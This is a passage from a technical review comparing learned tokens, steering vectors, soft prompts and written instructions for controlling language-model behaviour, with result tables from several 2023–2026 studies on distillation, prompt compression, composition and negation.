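Matching the full activations (squared distance) worked much better than matching only the angle (cosine loss). On Qwen3-1.7B, the cosine loss reached 83.3%, against 96.7% for squared distance, so the size of the gap depends partly on the model. Akar lists a strength of 2 for the cosine loss but doesn't explain how it relates to the target cosine, which can't exceed 1. A better-chosen value might have narrowed the gap. The only fixed opening he tried was "Hier ist meine Antwort auf Deutsch:".

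The position of the tokens mattered too. When Akar put the vocabulary tokens before the prompt instead of after it, the share of German answers on Gemma-2-2B fell from 86.7% to 60.0% at strength 2. A prefix can also affect the prompt's own activations, so he tried including those in the target, but this reduced the share to 33.3%, probably because there was much more to match. Li and Liang had found the opposite in their work on prefix tuning, where trained activations worked better before the input than between the input and the output. But they were training for whole tasks, while Akar was matching activations directly after the prompt, where a suffix is closer.

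Akar also tried a second behaviour, which trained inputs reproduced less well, so the German results may not carry over to other concepts.

### Suffixes that work on more than one prompt

The soft tokens show that an input can reach the steered activations, but not that one token can be reused across prompts to steer the model toward German. Akar trained 20 new soft tokens for each prompt, so each set could adapt to its question. A user would have to repeat the training for every new question, which requires more access to the model than adding the vector does.

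He did train reusable suffixes from vocabulary tokens. For each model, he searched for a single 20-token suffix that minimised the total loss over 20 prompts, then tested it on 30 new ones. He also tried the suffixes on related models, using the original 20 prompts.

| Trained on | Training prompts | New prompts | Related models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 90.0% | 73.3% | Gemma-1.1-2B 65.0%, Gemma-2-9B 5.0% |
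| Qwen3-1.7B | 95.0% | 80.0% | Qwen2.5-1.5B 95.0%, Qwen3-4B 60.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 95.0% | 96.7% | Llama-3.2-1B 95.0% |

A fixed input can therefore reproduce much of the vector's effect on prompts it wasn't trained on. This is the best evidence that a reusable learned token might work. Soft tokens have more freedom than vocabulary tokens, so 20 shared soft tokens should be able to do at least as well on the training prompts. Their performance on new prompts is harder to predict, because the extra freedom makes it easier to overfit.

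Transfer between models was uneven. The Gemma-2-2B suffix almost never worked on Gemma-2-9B, even though both models are in the same family. In another experiment, Akar stopped the search halfway, had a larger language model rewrite the suffix as readable text, then continued the search. When GPT-5.5 did the rewriting, the suffix found on Gemma-2-2B produced German for 96.7% of new prompts with that model and for all of them with Gemma-2-9B.

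The rewritten suffixes were not noticeably closer to the target activations than the others. They probably did better because they read as ordinary requests for German, which also work on other models. Low loss is therefore only a rough guide to how well an input will work. Akar gives no results for an unchanged "Please answer in German", the obvious input to try first. When he started the search on individual prompts from that sentence, the results were no better than when he started from a row of x's.

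He also ran the conversion in reverse, from suffixes to vectors. For each of the 30 prompts on Gemma-2-2B, he took the suffix trained for it and computed

recovered vector = activation with the suffix − activation without it

at the filler positions in the four layers. He then removed the suffix and added the recovered vector instead. At strength 2, each prompt's own vector produced German answers in 63.3% of cases. The average of all 30 vectors reached 80.0%, compared with 90.0% for the original German vector. Averaging probably helped by cancelling what was specific to each prompt. Akar tested the average on the same prompts that he had used to compute it, so it might do somewhat worse on new ones.

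These results suggest that the suffixes work at least partly by moving activations in the German direction. If they worked in some unrelated way, the recovered vectors should have had little effect.

### Training a single reusable token

A limited literature search found no study that trained one reusable token to reproduce a steering vector, either by matching activations or by matching a steered teacher's predictions. It also found none that trained such a token together with some of the model's weights. Among the closest studies, Akar's soft tokens were not reusable, and his reusable suffixes were made of ordinary vocabulary tokens. Lu and colleagues used a steered teacher but trained weights instead of a token. Hewitt and colleagues trained single reusable tokens, but on example answers rather than on a vector.

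The missing experiment would be fairly simple. Developers could give ~german one new embedding, train it on either loss, summed over many prompts, and test the token on new prompts and phrasings. The main uncertainty for activation matching is whether one embedding is enough. Akar tried no fewer than five vocabulary tokens, and longer suffixes tended to work better. Lester and colleagues' largest model needed only one soft token on its tasks, but they trained that token to produce the right outputs, which is less demanding than matching activations in several layers. For a single token, a steered teacher's predictions therefore look like the more promising target.

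Training a few weights along with the token would make the vector easier to reproduce, because the weights could change how later layers use the token. But the new weights could also affect prompts without the token. The operator could prevent this with software that uses the new weights only when the token is present, but a learned token is supposed to make special software unnecessary.

For German, there is little reason to use a vector, because the token can be trained directly on German answers, which are easy to collect. Activation matching or a steered teacher would be more useful for a vector that captures something people can't easily demonstrate, such as the difference Lu and colleagues found between a model's successful and unsuccessful attempts at a maths problem. But if the vector works on only some prompts, a token trained to copy it will probably fail on many of the others.

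## Does a learned token control behaviour better than the words it was trained from?

In self-distillation, a written instruction can replace the steering vector. The teacher is then the model with the instruction in its prompt, and the student is the same model with a learned token in place of the instruction. But if the instruction works well enough to train the token, a user could just type the instruction. Tokens trained from short instructions work about as well as the instructions themselves, and rarely much better. They are more useful when they replace a prompt of hundreds or thousands of tokens.

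### Distilling an instruction into one embedding

Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*, trained tokens for 15 behaviours that a program can check, such as answering in German, writing 10–50 words or using only capitals. Their main interest was in combining such tokens, but they also tested each one alone. For German, a training step works like this:

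1. Take a question and a German answer to it. A larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, wrote the answers in advance.
2. Give the frozen model the question followed by "Answer in German", and record the probabilities it assigns at each token of the answer.
3. Give the same model the question followed by ~german, and record its probabilities at the same positions.
4. Adjust the embedding of ~german to bring the second set of probabilities closer to the first.

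The loss is the KL divergence, which Lu and colleagues also used with their steered teacher, with a temperature τ added:

L = τ² × Σ p_teacher(v) × log(p_teacher(v) / p_student(v))

p(v) = exp(z(v)/τ) / Σ exp(z(u)/τ)

Here z(v) is the model's score for vocabulary entry v, and both sums run over the whole vocabulary. Radevski and colleagues set τ to 10, which flattens the probabilities. If the model scores "Der" 10 points above "Die", it normally gives "Der" about 22,000 times the probability. At τ = 10, it gives "Der" only 2.7 times the probability, so the student has to match the teacher's scores for unlikely words as well as its top choice. The factor τ² makes up for the smaller gradients at high temperature.

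They wrote ten paraphrases of each instruction, such as "Respond in German", and gave the teacher a random one for each example to keep the embedding from fitting one particular wording. The embedding starts as the average of the embeddings of the instruction's tokens, so it begins much closer to its intended meaning than Hewitt and colleagues' tokens did. Each behaviour has 50,000 training examples, which the model goes through twice.

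The table shows the percentage of answers that satisfied the requested behaviour, averaged over all 15.

| Model | Instruction | Token | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 3B | 92.0 | 93.4 | 95.5 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 90.4 | 91.1 | 94.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 93.2 | 92.7 | 93.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.7 | 92.0 | 91.5 |

The token stayed within 1.4 points of the instruction on every model, far closer than Stolfo and colleagues' steering vectors came on other format instructions. This is a good result for a one-token input, but it gives little reason to prefer the token to the words. Radevski and colleagues drew the written instruction at random from the ten paraphrases, and a user who tried several and kept the best might close the remaining gap.

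Using the token and the written instruction together raised the Llama models' scores by about 3.5 points and made little difference to the Qwen models. The gain was largest on the four behaviours that scored lowest (German, title case, 70–90 words and three sentences), where Llama 3 8B went from 81.2% to 88.7%. The token may add something that the words lack, or the gain may come from making the same request twice. Radevski and colleagues don't report the natural comparison, which is a prompt with the instruction written twice.

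### Compressing a long prompt

Companies often put a long system prompt in front of every conversation to set the model's role, tone and rules. Mu, Li and Goodman (2023) made an early attempt to shorten such prompts in *Learning to Compress Prompts with Gist Tokens*. They placed a new token, the gist token, after the instruction and blocked all later tokens from attending to the instruction. Later tokens could still attend to the gist token, so the model had to learn to store what it needed from the instruction in that token.

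Unlike a learned token, a gist token has the same embedding for every instruction. The activations that the model computes in the layers above it carry the instruction's content, so an operator has to store those activations rather than type the token. Gist training also changes the model's weights, which training a learned token does not. But the trained model can then compress a new instruction without further training, whereas a learned token has to be trained for each instruction.

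Mu and colleagues compressed instructions averaging 26 tokens into a single "gist" token. They had ChatGPT compare the answers with those of a model trained without compression. A win rate of 50% would mean the two were equally good. On hand-written instructions unlike the training data, the compressed version won 45.8% of comparisons with LLaMA-7B and 42.5% with FLAN-T5-XXL. Exact details were a weak point. When an instruction asked for a category from a list that included "Arts & Culture", one gist model answered "Culture". *A Silver Bullet or a Compromise for Full Attention?* (2024) later found the same weakness in longer texts, where gist tokens fell behind the uncompressed text particularly on tasks that required exact recall. *Fix the Structural Bottleneck* (2026) offers a partial explanation. Gist tokens attend to the text independently of one another, so several often draw on the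 same part and leave other parts poorly covered.

Dong, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Single Token to Replace Long System Prompts in LLMs*, kept the model frozen and trained a single embedding for each system prompt. They call it a Behavior-Equivalent Token. Like Radevski and colleagues, they distil the prompt's effect on the model's predictions, with τ = 2 and answers that the model itself wrote under the full prompt. They also train the token to preserve the prompt's text, with the help of a second token:

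1. Train a helper token, once for each model, that makes the model repeat whatever text comes before it.
2. Train the new token so that, when the helper follows it, the model writes out the original system prompt.
3. At the same time, train the new token by self-distillation. The total loss is 0.1 × the reconstruction loss + 0.9 × the distillation loss.
4. Discard the helper and use the new token in place of the system prompt.

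Reconstruction alone is a poor training objective for a token meant to control behaviour. Earlier researchers trained single embeddings, called memory tokens, that make a frozen model recite more than a thousand tokens of text. But a model that can recite a prompt doesn't necessarily follow it. In a role-playing test on Llama-3.2-1B, responses generated with a memory token beat a reference answer in 0.08% of comparisons, while responses with no system prompt beat it in 17.7%.

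Dong and colleagues used two main tests. In the role-playing test, a prompt of about 337 tokens describes a character, and GPT-4o compares the model's answer with a reference answer. In the maths test, GSM8K, a prompt of about 1,584 tokens contains worked examples. The first three columns of numbers show win rates or accuracy in percent. The last column, calculated from their scores, shows the share of the prompt's improvement that the token kept.

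| Test and model | No prompt | Full prompt | Token | Improvement kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-playing, Llama-3.2-1B | 17.7 | 47.6 | 46.7 | 97% |
| Role-playing, Llama-3.2-3B | 41.8 | 65.4 | 66.5 | 105% |
| Role-playing, Llama-3.1-8B | 60.4 | 69.3 | 66.2 | 65% |
| Role-playing, Qwen3-4B | 38.8 | 94.5 | 92.9 | 97% |
| Maths, Llama-3.2-1B | 42.0 | 43.6 | 43.0 | 62% |
| Maths, Llama-3.2-3B | 70.2 | 74.3 | 74.4 | 101% |
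| Maths, Llama-3.1-8B | 73.7 | 82.0 | 81.7 | 97% |
| Maths, Qwen3-4B | 70.0 | 82.4 | 83.2 | 106% |

Dong and colleagues report that the token keeps 98.9% of the full prompt's performance on average. This overstates the token's effect, because the models get much of their score with no prompt. The token keeps an average of 91% of the full prompt's improvement over no prompt, which is still impressive for one embedding. The smallest model keeps only 62%, but this means little because the full prompt improved its accuracy by only 1.6 points.

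Both parts of the loss mattered. Without reconstruction, the token did worse in all eight cases, and its role-playing score on Qwen3-4B fell from 92.9 to 71.8. Distillation also worked much better than ordinary prompt tuning on the reference answers in the training data, which scored 65.5 on the same test. Radevski and colleagues did not need reconstruction, probably because "Answer in German" contains little information to preserve.

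Neither test depends much on looking up specific facts in the prompt, such as a price or a phone number. Gist tokens had trouble with exact wording, so an operator should check that a learned token preserves such details before replacing a prompt that contains them.

### Whether the student can beat its teacher

A token distilled from an instruction can score better than the instruction itself, even though it is trained to copy the instruction's effect. The loss is lowest when the student's predictions equal the teacher's, so perfect training would produce an exact copy. Dong and colleagues describe their aim as recovering the full prompt's behaviour rather than outperforming it, but their token scored slightly higher than the full prompt in three of the eight cases above. The difference was larger on dialogues from the Harry Potter books, where they measured perplexity, which is lower when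 a model gives the real reply a higher probability. A prompt with two example dialogues gave a perplexity of 26.1, and the token that replaced it gave 20.3.

One way a token could control behaviour better than the words it was trained from is by averaging over paraphrases. Suppose that with nine of ten paraphrases, the model gives "Der" a probability of 0.9 as the first word and "The" 0.1, but with the tenth it gives "Der" only 0.3. The single prediction that best fits all ten is their average, 0.84 for "Der". If the model always writes its most likely word, it will start in German every time with the token, as it does with each of the nine good paraphrases, but only nine times in ten with a paraphrase chosen at random.

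A similar effect might occur across questions. One embedding has to work for thousands of them, so it may reproduce the instruction's usual effect but not its occasional failures. Nobody seems to have tested this directly. The perplexity result could also be due to less confident predictions. A student that only approximates its teacher tends to be less confident, which lowers perplexity if the teacher was overconfident, whether or not the dialogue improves.

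All of these would be gains in consistency, where the model does more regularly something it could already do. For a gain in ability, the token needs a better teacher. *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts* (2026) uses a copy of the model trained further with reinforcement learning. The method samples this teacher's answers, keeps those that a verifier accepts, and trains a soft prompt that makes the original model more likely to write them. The soft prompt is therefore not limited to what an instruction could get from the original model. It is still limited to what some input could make the frozen model do, and Petrov and colleagues' results suggest that this mostly means skills the model already has.

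Radevski and colleagues' larger model wrote the answers, but the small model supplied the probabilities that the student had to match, so the token could have learned little from the larger model.

### Training a token on definitions

A token can also learn from words without a teacher. In *Concept Tokens*, Sastre and Rosá (2026) collect several definitions of a concept and replace its name with a new token wherever it occurs. They then train the token's embedding, with the ordinary next-token loss, to make the definitions more likely. The training data contain no examples of the behaviour. The embedding could memorise a single definition that begins with the token, as a memory token does, but it can't memorise many different ones. Sastre and Rosá hypothesise that the best embedding for many definitions will be the one that captures the concept.

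They first tried this on hallucinations, the false statements that models make up. GPT-5 wrote 20 paragraphs defining hallucinations, using the word 102 times. They tested the token on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with 1,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from Wikipedia, but gave the model no articles to consult. A Gemini model sorted the responses into correct answers, hallucinations and responses that gave no answer. Precision is the percentage of attempted answers that were correct.

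| Added to the system prompt | Correct | Hallucinated | No answer | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25.1 | 28.7 | 46.2 | 46.7 |
| "Do not generate" + token | 17.6 | 21.9 | 60.5 | 44.6 |
| "Generate" + token | 16.5 | 31.2 | 52.3 | 34.6 |
| "Do not generate hallucinations" | 15.5 | 19.1 | 65.4 | 44.8 |
| All 20 definitions, then the same sentence | 17.5 | 21.6 | 60.9 | 44.8 |

The negated token reduced hallucinations by about a quarter, but it reduced correct answers by even more. The model attempted fewer questions without getting a larger share of them right. Sastre and Rosá suggest that the model can't reliably predict when its answer will be wrong, in which case no wording of this request would help much. The token had no advantage over the plain word "hallucinations", which gave the same precision and even fewer hallucinations.

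Asserting the token lowered precision by 12 points, too much to put down to chance. However, hallucinations rose by only 25 per 1,000 questions, and refusals also became more common. Refusals rose whether the prompt asserted or negated the token, so part of the change may come from putting a strange word in the system prompt. Testing an untrained token in the same two sentences would have shown how large this part is, but Sastre and Rosá didn't do so.

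The token did much better on recasting, a concept that the model knew less well. In recasting, a language teacher repeats a pupil's sentence in correct form without pointing out the mistake. When a pupil writes "she like reading", the teacher might reply, "She likes reading. What kind of books does she enjoy?" Sastre and Rosá trained a token on eight definitions of recasting and tested it on 306 answers by Uruguayan schoolchildren, 215 of which contained mistakes. Every system prompt asked the model to converse with the learner and ask short follow-up questions. The percentages below show how human annotators classified the replies.

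| Instruction about correcting | Wrong answer: recast | Wrong answer: explicit correction | Correct answer: left alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.3 | 23.7 | 92.3 |
| Use the technique (token) | 62.3 | 26.0 | 46.2 |
| Use the technique ("recasting") | 16.7 | 78.1 | 29.7 |
| Eight definitions, then "recasting" | 94.0 | 5.6 | 9.9 |
| Do not use the technique (token) | 20.5 | 7.9 | 97.8 |

The token produced nearly four times as many recasts as the word "recasting", which mostly led the model to correct mistakes openly. The full definitions produced the most recasts, but they also made the model correct 90% of the answers that had no mistakes. They also interfered with the other instructions, and the model asked a follow-up question in 63% of its replies, compared with 98% with the token.

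Which method is better overall depends on how often the pupils make mistakes. Counting a reply as good when it recasts a wrong answer or leaves a correct one alone, the definitions gave 211 good replies out of 306 and the token gave 176. In a class where only half of the answers had mistakes, the token would do better than the definitions by about two percentage points, and giving no instruction would do better than both. The comparison did not include a short description. A single sentence such as "Repeat the pupil's answer correctly, without pointing out the mistake" might have worked as well as the token, without the side effects of eight paragraphs.

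The recasting test is weak evidence that the token itself can be negated. With the negated token, recasts fell only from 50 to 44, while explicit corrections fell from 51 to 17. The prompt told the model not to use the technique "to correct mistakes", and those ordinary words may account for most of the drop in explicit corrections.

In a third experiment, Sastre and Rosá tested whether a token could add knowledge. They trained one token on the Wikipedia article about the Eiffel Tower and another on a 35-page article about the "Austral Tower", an invented landmark in Montevideo. With the first token, the model gave the right location and builder. With the second, it identified the tower as a famous building in Montevideo but made up the builder, dates and height. The token could bring out knowledge the model already had, but it could not reliably supply facts the model lacked. They trained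 for only three passes through the articles, so longer training might have stored more. Memory tokens show that an embedding can hold a long text, but also that a model may be unable to use information that it can recite.

### Training cost and savings per call

Dong and colleagues calculate that training one token takes about 3,900 trillion arithmetic operations. Each request then takes 1.3 trillion operations instead of 9.4 trillion, so the savings make up for the training after about 481 requests. Users also wait less time for the first word of the answer, which fell from 118 to 48 milliseconds with the maths prompt on Qwen3-4B. The calculation appears to leave out the helper token, which they trained on about a gigabyte of text. Training the helper token probably takes far more computation than training a single prompt's token, but it only has to be done once per model.

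Most of these savings disappear if the software stores the system prompt's keys and values for reuse. Mu and colleagues found that a gist token for LLaMA-7B cut computation by 40% compared with no storage, but by only 0.11% compared with storing the full instruction, which was short. They estimate that attending to 2,000 stored tokens adds about 10% to the computation needed to process a new one. If the same were true of Dong and colleagues' example, the token would save about 0.13 trillion operations per request and would need around 30,000 requests to make up for the computation used to train it. A popular product might reach that number within hours, but the saving per request would be small.

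Memory can be a better reason to compress a prompt. Mu and colleagues calculate that each stored token takes up about 1 megabyte in LLaMA-7B, so a prompt as long as the maths one would need about 1.7 gigabytes. Newer models usually need less per token, but an operator who keeps hundreds of different system prompts ready could still save a lot of memory. But the operator would have to retrain the token whenever its prompt changed.

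Replacing a short instruction with a learned token saves very little compute. Every training step runs the teacher, runs the student and sends the gradient back, which takes about as much compute as running the model three times. If each of Radevski and colleagues' 50,000 examples has 200 tokens, going through them twice takes as much compute as processing 60 million tokens. "Answer in German" is about three tokens long, so replacing it with ~german saves two tokens per use, and it would take 30 million uses to make up for the training. A token like this needs another advantage, and Radevski and colleagues looked for one in requests that combine several behaviours.

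## Can learned tokens be combined and negated?

Models can follow two or three learned tokens at once, but this usually takes extra training. Outside one family of models, the tokens alone do no better than the same requests in plain words. Using the tokens and the plain-word requests together works best. Putting "not" in front of a token removes most of its effect, but researchers have tried this only with behaviours that the model rarely shows anyway.

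People can follow the instruction "Answer in German, in lowercase, in under 50 words" the first time they hear it, because each part means what it means elsewhere. This is one reason Hewitt and colleagues want new words for models. There is also a practical reason to combine tokens, since fifteen optional behaviours have 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possible combinations, far too many to train a token for each.

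A learned token may not work when it is negated or combined with another. If ~german appears in training only in "Give me a ~german answer", training does not optimize it to work anywhere else. Tokens trained on that one phrasing lost about a quarter of their effect when the request was worded differently. Adding a second learned token is a bigger change, because the two tokens never appeared together during training.

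### Training a token for "and"

Radevski and colleagues found that putting one token after another often failed to combine them, so they trained a composition token, ~and, to go between them. They used the same self-distillation as for single tokens. The teacher gets a question followed by two written instructions, such as "Answer in Spanish. Use 10 to 50 words", and the student gets the question followed by ~spanish ~and ~10-50words. The two behaviour tokens, trained earlier, stay frozen, so only the embedding of ~and changes.

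Freezing the behaviour tokens means ~and has to work with them as they are. Otherwise, training could make a pair work by changing its two tokens to suit each other, and a behaviour token trained later would not have had that adjustment.

The loss has an extra term, the orthogonality penalty:

L = L_distillation + λ × Σ [e_and · e_b / (‖e_and‖ ‖e_b‖)]²

Here e_and is the embedding of ~and, e_b is the embedding of a behaviour token, and the sum runs over the behaviour tokens used in this training. The expression in brackets is the cosine similarity between the two embeddings. Suppose λ = 0.5 and ~and points halfway between two behaviour tokens that are at right angles to each other. Its cosine similarity with each is 0.71, so the squares sum to 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and the penalty is 0.5. If ~and is at right angles to both, the penalty is zero. The penalty is meant to stop ~and from copying the behaviours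 it trains with. An ~and that partly meant "in Spanish" would improve results on the Spanish training pairs but worsen them on the others.

Radevski and colleagues kept four behaviours out of this training: responding in German, in title case, in 70–90 words and in three sentences. Each behaviour has its own trained token, but ~and never appeared next to that token during training. The table shows how often, in percent, Qwen3-4B produced both behaviours in a pair. "New" pairs include at least one of the four. Order sensitivity is the difference in accuracy between the two orders of a pair, averaged over pairs.

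| Starting point for ~and | Penalty | Familiar pairs | New pairs | Order sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ~and | – | 73.6 | 49.7 | 27.0 |
| Zero vector | No | 94.5 | 66.9 | 11.2 |
| Zero vector | Yes | 93.7 | 69.1 | 6.2 |
| The ordinary word "and" | No | 94.2 | 55.2 | 9.4 |
| The ordinary word "and" | Yes | 94.2 | 70.8 | 7.1 |
| Average of the behaviour tokens | No | 94.3 | 58.4 | 8.6 |
| Average of the behaviour tokens | Yes | 93.5 | 64.4 | 6.2 |

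Most of the improvement comes simply from having a trained ~and. Radevski and colleagues call the penalty critical, but its effect depends on the starting point. It adds 15.6 points when ~and starts as the ordinary word "and", but only 2.2 when it starts as the zero vector, as in their main experiments. That 2.2-point gain may be due to chance. When they varied λ with the zero start, two of the three penalties lowered accuracy on new pairs, from 67.6% without a penalty to 65.0% at λ = 0.25 and 63.9% at λ = 1, while λ = 0.5 raised it to 69.1%.

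### Results on new combinations

The main test used Qwen3-8B, with 1,000 questions for every combination in every order. An answer counted only if it satisfied all the requested behaviours. The ~and token was trained only on pairs, so every triple was larger than any combination in its training, even when the behaviours themselves had appeared there.

| Method | Familiar pairs | New pairs | Familiar triples | New triples |
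|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | 90.7 | 71.8 | 83.7 | 54.0 |
| Tokens side by side | 81.3 | 62.1 | 59.6 | 33.2 |
| Tokens joined by the ordinary word "and" | 82.9 | 66.4 | 68.8 | 47.1 |
| Tokens joined by ~and | 90.9 | 76.9 | 83.1 | 59.5 |
| Tokens joined by ~and, plus instructions | 92.2 | 76.3 | 87.9 | 62.9 |
| Merged LoRA adapters | 81.5 | 44.8 | 58.4 | 17.6 |
| LM-Steer (trained changes to the final activations) | 18.1 | 13.4 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
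| Sum of steering vectors | 1.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

Tokens and written instructions did about equally well on familiar behaviours, and tokens led by about five points on new ones. The new combinations are also harder, because written instructions lost 19 points on new pairs even though they involve no training. For example, German is difficult to combine with title case because it has its own rules for capital letters.

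The order of the tokens in a triple greatly affected accuracy, which differed by an average of 25.5 points between the best and worst orders, compared with 18.1 for written instructions and 15.2 for both together. (Another table in the same paper gives 21.2, 15.1 and 12.4, which leaves the ranking unchanged.) A developer could partly avoid this by finding the best order for each triple and having software apply it, but someone typing the tokens by hand wouldn't know which order to use. With the best orders, the tokens reached 70.7% accuracy on new triples and the instructions 63.9%.

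The advantage over instructions does not carry over to most other models. These are the results for new combinations on all eight:

| Model | Pairs: instructions | Pairs: tokens | Pairs: both | Triples: instructions | Triples: tokens | Triples: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 68.9 | 69.1 | 69.2 | 55.6 | 60.7 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.8 | 76.9 | 76.3 | 54.0 | 59.5 | 62.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 72.2 | 75.2 | 78.3 | 61.4 | 68.0 | 69.2 |
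| Llama 3, 3B | 66.7 | 69.3 | 74.9 | 33.8 | 33.9 | 43.4 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 67.8 | 67.0 | 76.3 | 40.2 | 39.5 | 52.9 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 53.2 | 53.2 | 53.5 | 32.5 | 35.5 | 37.2 |
| OLMo-7B | 56.8 | 56.9 | 60.9 | 30.9 | 28.4 | 37.5 |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 39.9 | 37.4 | 49.5 | 21.1 | 18.8 | 26.7 |

Instructions beat tokens with Llama 3 8B and Gemma 3 4B, and with OLMo-7B on triples. Averaged over the five models outside the Qwen family, the two methods are within half a point of each other. One possible reason the Qwen results differ is that a Qwen model wrote all the training answers, which may have suited the other Qwen models better.

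Combining the tokens with written instructions beat instructions alone on every model, by an average of 5 points on pairs of behaviours and 7 on triples. This is the study's most useful result for anyone who wants reliable control, but, as with single behaviours, the study did not compare the combination with a prompt that contains the instructions twice.

When four behaviours were combined, tokens alone were less accurate than instructions. Radevski and colleagues trained one more token, for answers in JSON, a structured data format, and tested it on Qwen3-14B in combination with a language, a length and a format or structure. Going from three behaviours to four, accuracy fell from 76.3% to 53.5% with tokens, from 70.6% to 64.4% with instructions, and from 78.0% to 67.5% with both. Reordering the four tokens changed accuracy by an average of 60 points. Adding combinations of three behaviours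 to the training of ~and gave mixed results. On Qwen3-8B, it reduced order sensitivity and left accuracy about the same, while on Qwen3-14B, accuracy on new combinations of three fell from 68.0% to 63.9%.

These tests also always put the question first and the tokens after it. They show that a model can read a list of learned tokens, but not that it can use them freely in sentences.

### Why the steering vectors scored almost zero

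Steering vectors scored 0.5% on new pairs, but this doesn't prove that they can't be combined, because the setup was crude. Radevski and colleagues multiplied every vector by 3, summed the vectors for the requested behaviours and added the result at layer 10. A judge model rated the output's quality at 1.1 on a scale from 1 to 5, so the steering had broken the text. That could easily happen if the summed vector was too long. The sum of three equally long vectors at right angles to one another is 1.7 times as long as each of them. The paper gives no test scores for single vectors, so it is unclear whether combining them caused the problem.

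Stolfo and colleagues chose a separate layer for each instruction. In Phi-3, they used layer 16 for German, 18 for lowercase and 28 for capitals. They didn't steer when no layer helped. They also tried pairs of instructions, combining a format with a length, or lowercase with avoiding a word. Adding each vector at its own layer made Phi-3 follow both instructions more often.

*Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (Kang, Gurgurov et al., 2026) tested the same idea on four Llama and Qwen models, combining a vector for one of nine languages with a vector for conciseness. Language steering worked best at an early layer and conciseness at a middle one (layers 10 and 22 in Qwen2.5-14B). At the latest layer tested, language steering scored close to zero at every strength. When each vector was applied at its own layer and strength, the models could give short answers in the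 requested language. But the combination still scored below written instructions on average, and results varied a lot between languages. One answer the paper presents as a success, from Llama-3.1-8B on vaccination, is a single line of ungrammatical German.

Kang and colleagues suggest that vectors combine well when they are at right angles, because adding one then doesn't change how far the activation extends along the other. Their language and conciseness vectors are nearly at right angles but overlap slightly in later layers. The researchers tested too few behaviours to establish this explanation.

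LM-Steer may have suffered from the way it was combined too. It changes the final activation by multiplying it by a trained matrix, stored as a product of two smaller ones. If the products for two behaviours are A₁A₂ and B₁B₂, their sum would apply both changes. The formula in the paper adds the smaller matrices first:

(A₁ + B₁)(A₂ + B₂) = A₁A₂ + B₁B₂ + A₁B₂ + B₁A₂

The last two terms mix parts of different behaviours, and no training step ever checked what they do.

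Exact word counts are a poor test of steering vectors. Increasing the strength of Stolfo and colleagues' brevity vector shortens a response but doesn't set its exact length. Asked for a film plot, Phi-3 wrote 324 words at strength 0, 203 at 10, 81 at 20 and 23 at 40. A strength of 20 gives 70–90 words here, but another question would need a different strength. Stolfo and colleagues also made vectors for exact numbers of sentences. These significantly improved compliance for four of the five lengths they tried, but the prompt also included the written instruction.

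Letter case is a fairer test. With Phi-3 and Gemma 2 2B, vectors for lowercase and capitals worked better on their own than the written instructions did. Several of the 15 behaviours are therefore well suited to steering, so a score near zero is hard to explain unless the settings were bad.

With better settings, vectors would probably still have ranked behind instructions and tokens on strict formats, though by less than the table suggests. In Stolfo and colleagues' format tests, single vectors produced compliant answers at most about 30% of the time. If vectors succeeded independently at that rate, two would both succeed about 9% of the time, and three about 3%. The ranking might be different for tone and style, but Radevski and colleagues tested only behaviours that a program can check.

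### Tokens trained together

Hewitt and colleagues put the combinations into the training data instead. They trained three tokens jointly: ~short, ~numerical for answers with more numbers, and ~likely for answers that are more probable than a reference answer under a Gemini model. These requests can conflict, since a short answer has less room for numbers.

To make the data, they asked Gemini to edit answers to be shorter or to contain more numbers. For ~likely, they sampled many answers and kept those whose average log-probability was at least 0.03 higher than the reference answer's. They then checked each answer for the other two properties and wrote a request for every combination of properties it had. For example, they used a short answer with many numbers to train ~short, ~numerical and the two together.

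The comparison method was few-shot prompting, with five training examples of the requested combination in the prompt. The score is the share of answers that show the requested property. For combinations, it is the harmonic mean of the shares for the individual properties.

| Request | Few-shot prompting | Learned tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Numerical | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Likely | 0.28 | 0.67 |
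| Short and numerical | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Short and likely | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Numerical and likely | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| All three | 0.39 | 0.48 |

The harmonic mean of the shares of answers that meet each requirement is a more lenient measure than the share that meet all of them at once. With few-shot prompting, 42% of the answers to "short and numerical" were short and 89% had enough numbers. The harmonic mean is 0.57, but at most 42% of the answers can have had both properties.

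The tokens' advantage comes entirely from requests that include ~likely. This fits the idea that tokens are most useful for concepts that are hard to put into words, but much of ~likely's success may come from making answers short. Of the answers to a request for ~likely alone, 63% were short, and answers to ~short were "likely" more often (72%) than answers to ~likely (67%). Hewitt and colleagues reply that the model doesn't just shorten everything. When they asked for numerical and likely answers, only 4% were short, and 24% were likely, compared with 11% for few-shot prompting. So ~likely seems to capture something besides brevity, but it works much less well when the answer can't be short.

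When the request included all three, few-shot prompting gave answers with enough numbers 87% of the time but likely answers only 24% of the time. With the learned tokens, 47% of answers had enough numbers and 67% were likely.

All seven requests in the table also occurred in the training data, so unlike the experiment with ~and, this one doesn't test new combinations. The comparison with few-shot prompting is also uneven, because the tokens were trained on hundreds of examples and few-shot prompting used five.

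### Negation and free phrasing

Hewitt and colleagues also trained five tokens on several phrasings each, and these came closer to ordinary language. The tokens stood for single-sentence answers, frequent use of "like", flattery, refusals and wrong answers. They trained each one on ten positive phrasings and six negated ones, such as "Give me a not ~flattery answer". In the negated examples they swapped the two responses, so the model's normal answer became the preferred one. Two of the positive phrasings combined the token with the word "natural".

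The table shows averages over the five concepts. For positive requests, the score is the percentage of the gap to the training data that the token closed. For negated concepts, it is 100% minus that percentage. The last column shows results with the hinge loss added, which discourages long embeddings.

| Request | One phrasing | Several phrasings | Several phrasings and hinge loss |
|---|---|---|---|
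| One concept, negated | 76% | 89% | 91% |
| Two concepts | 52% | 76% | 54% |
| Two concepts, with negation | 80% | 76% | 89% |

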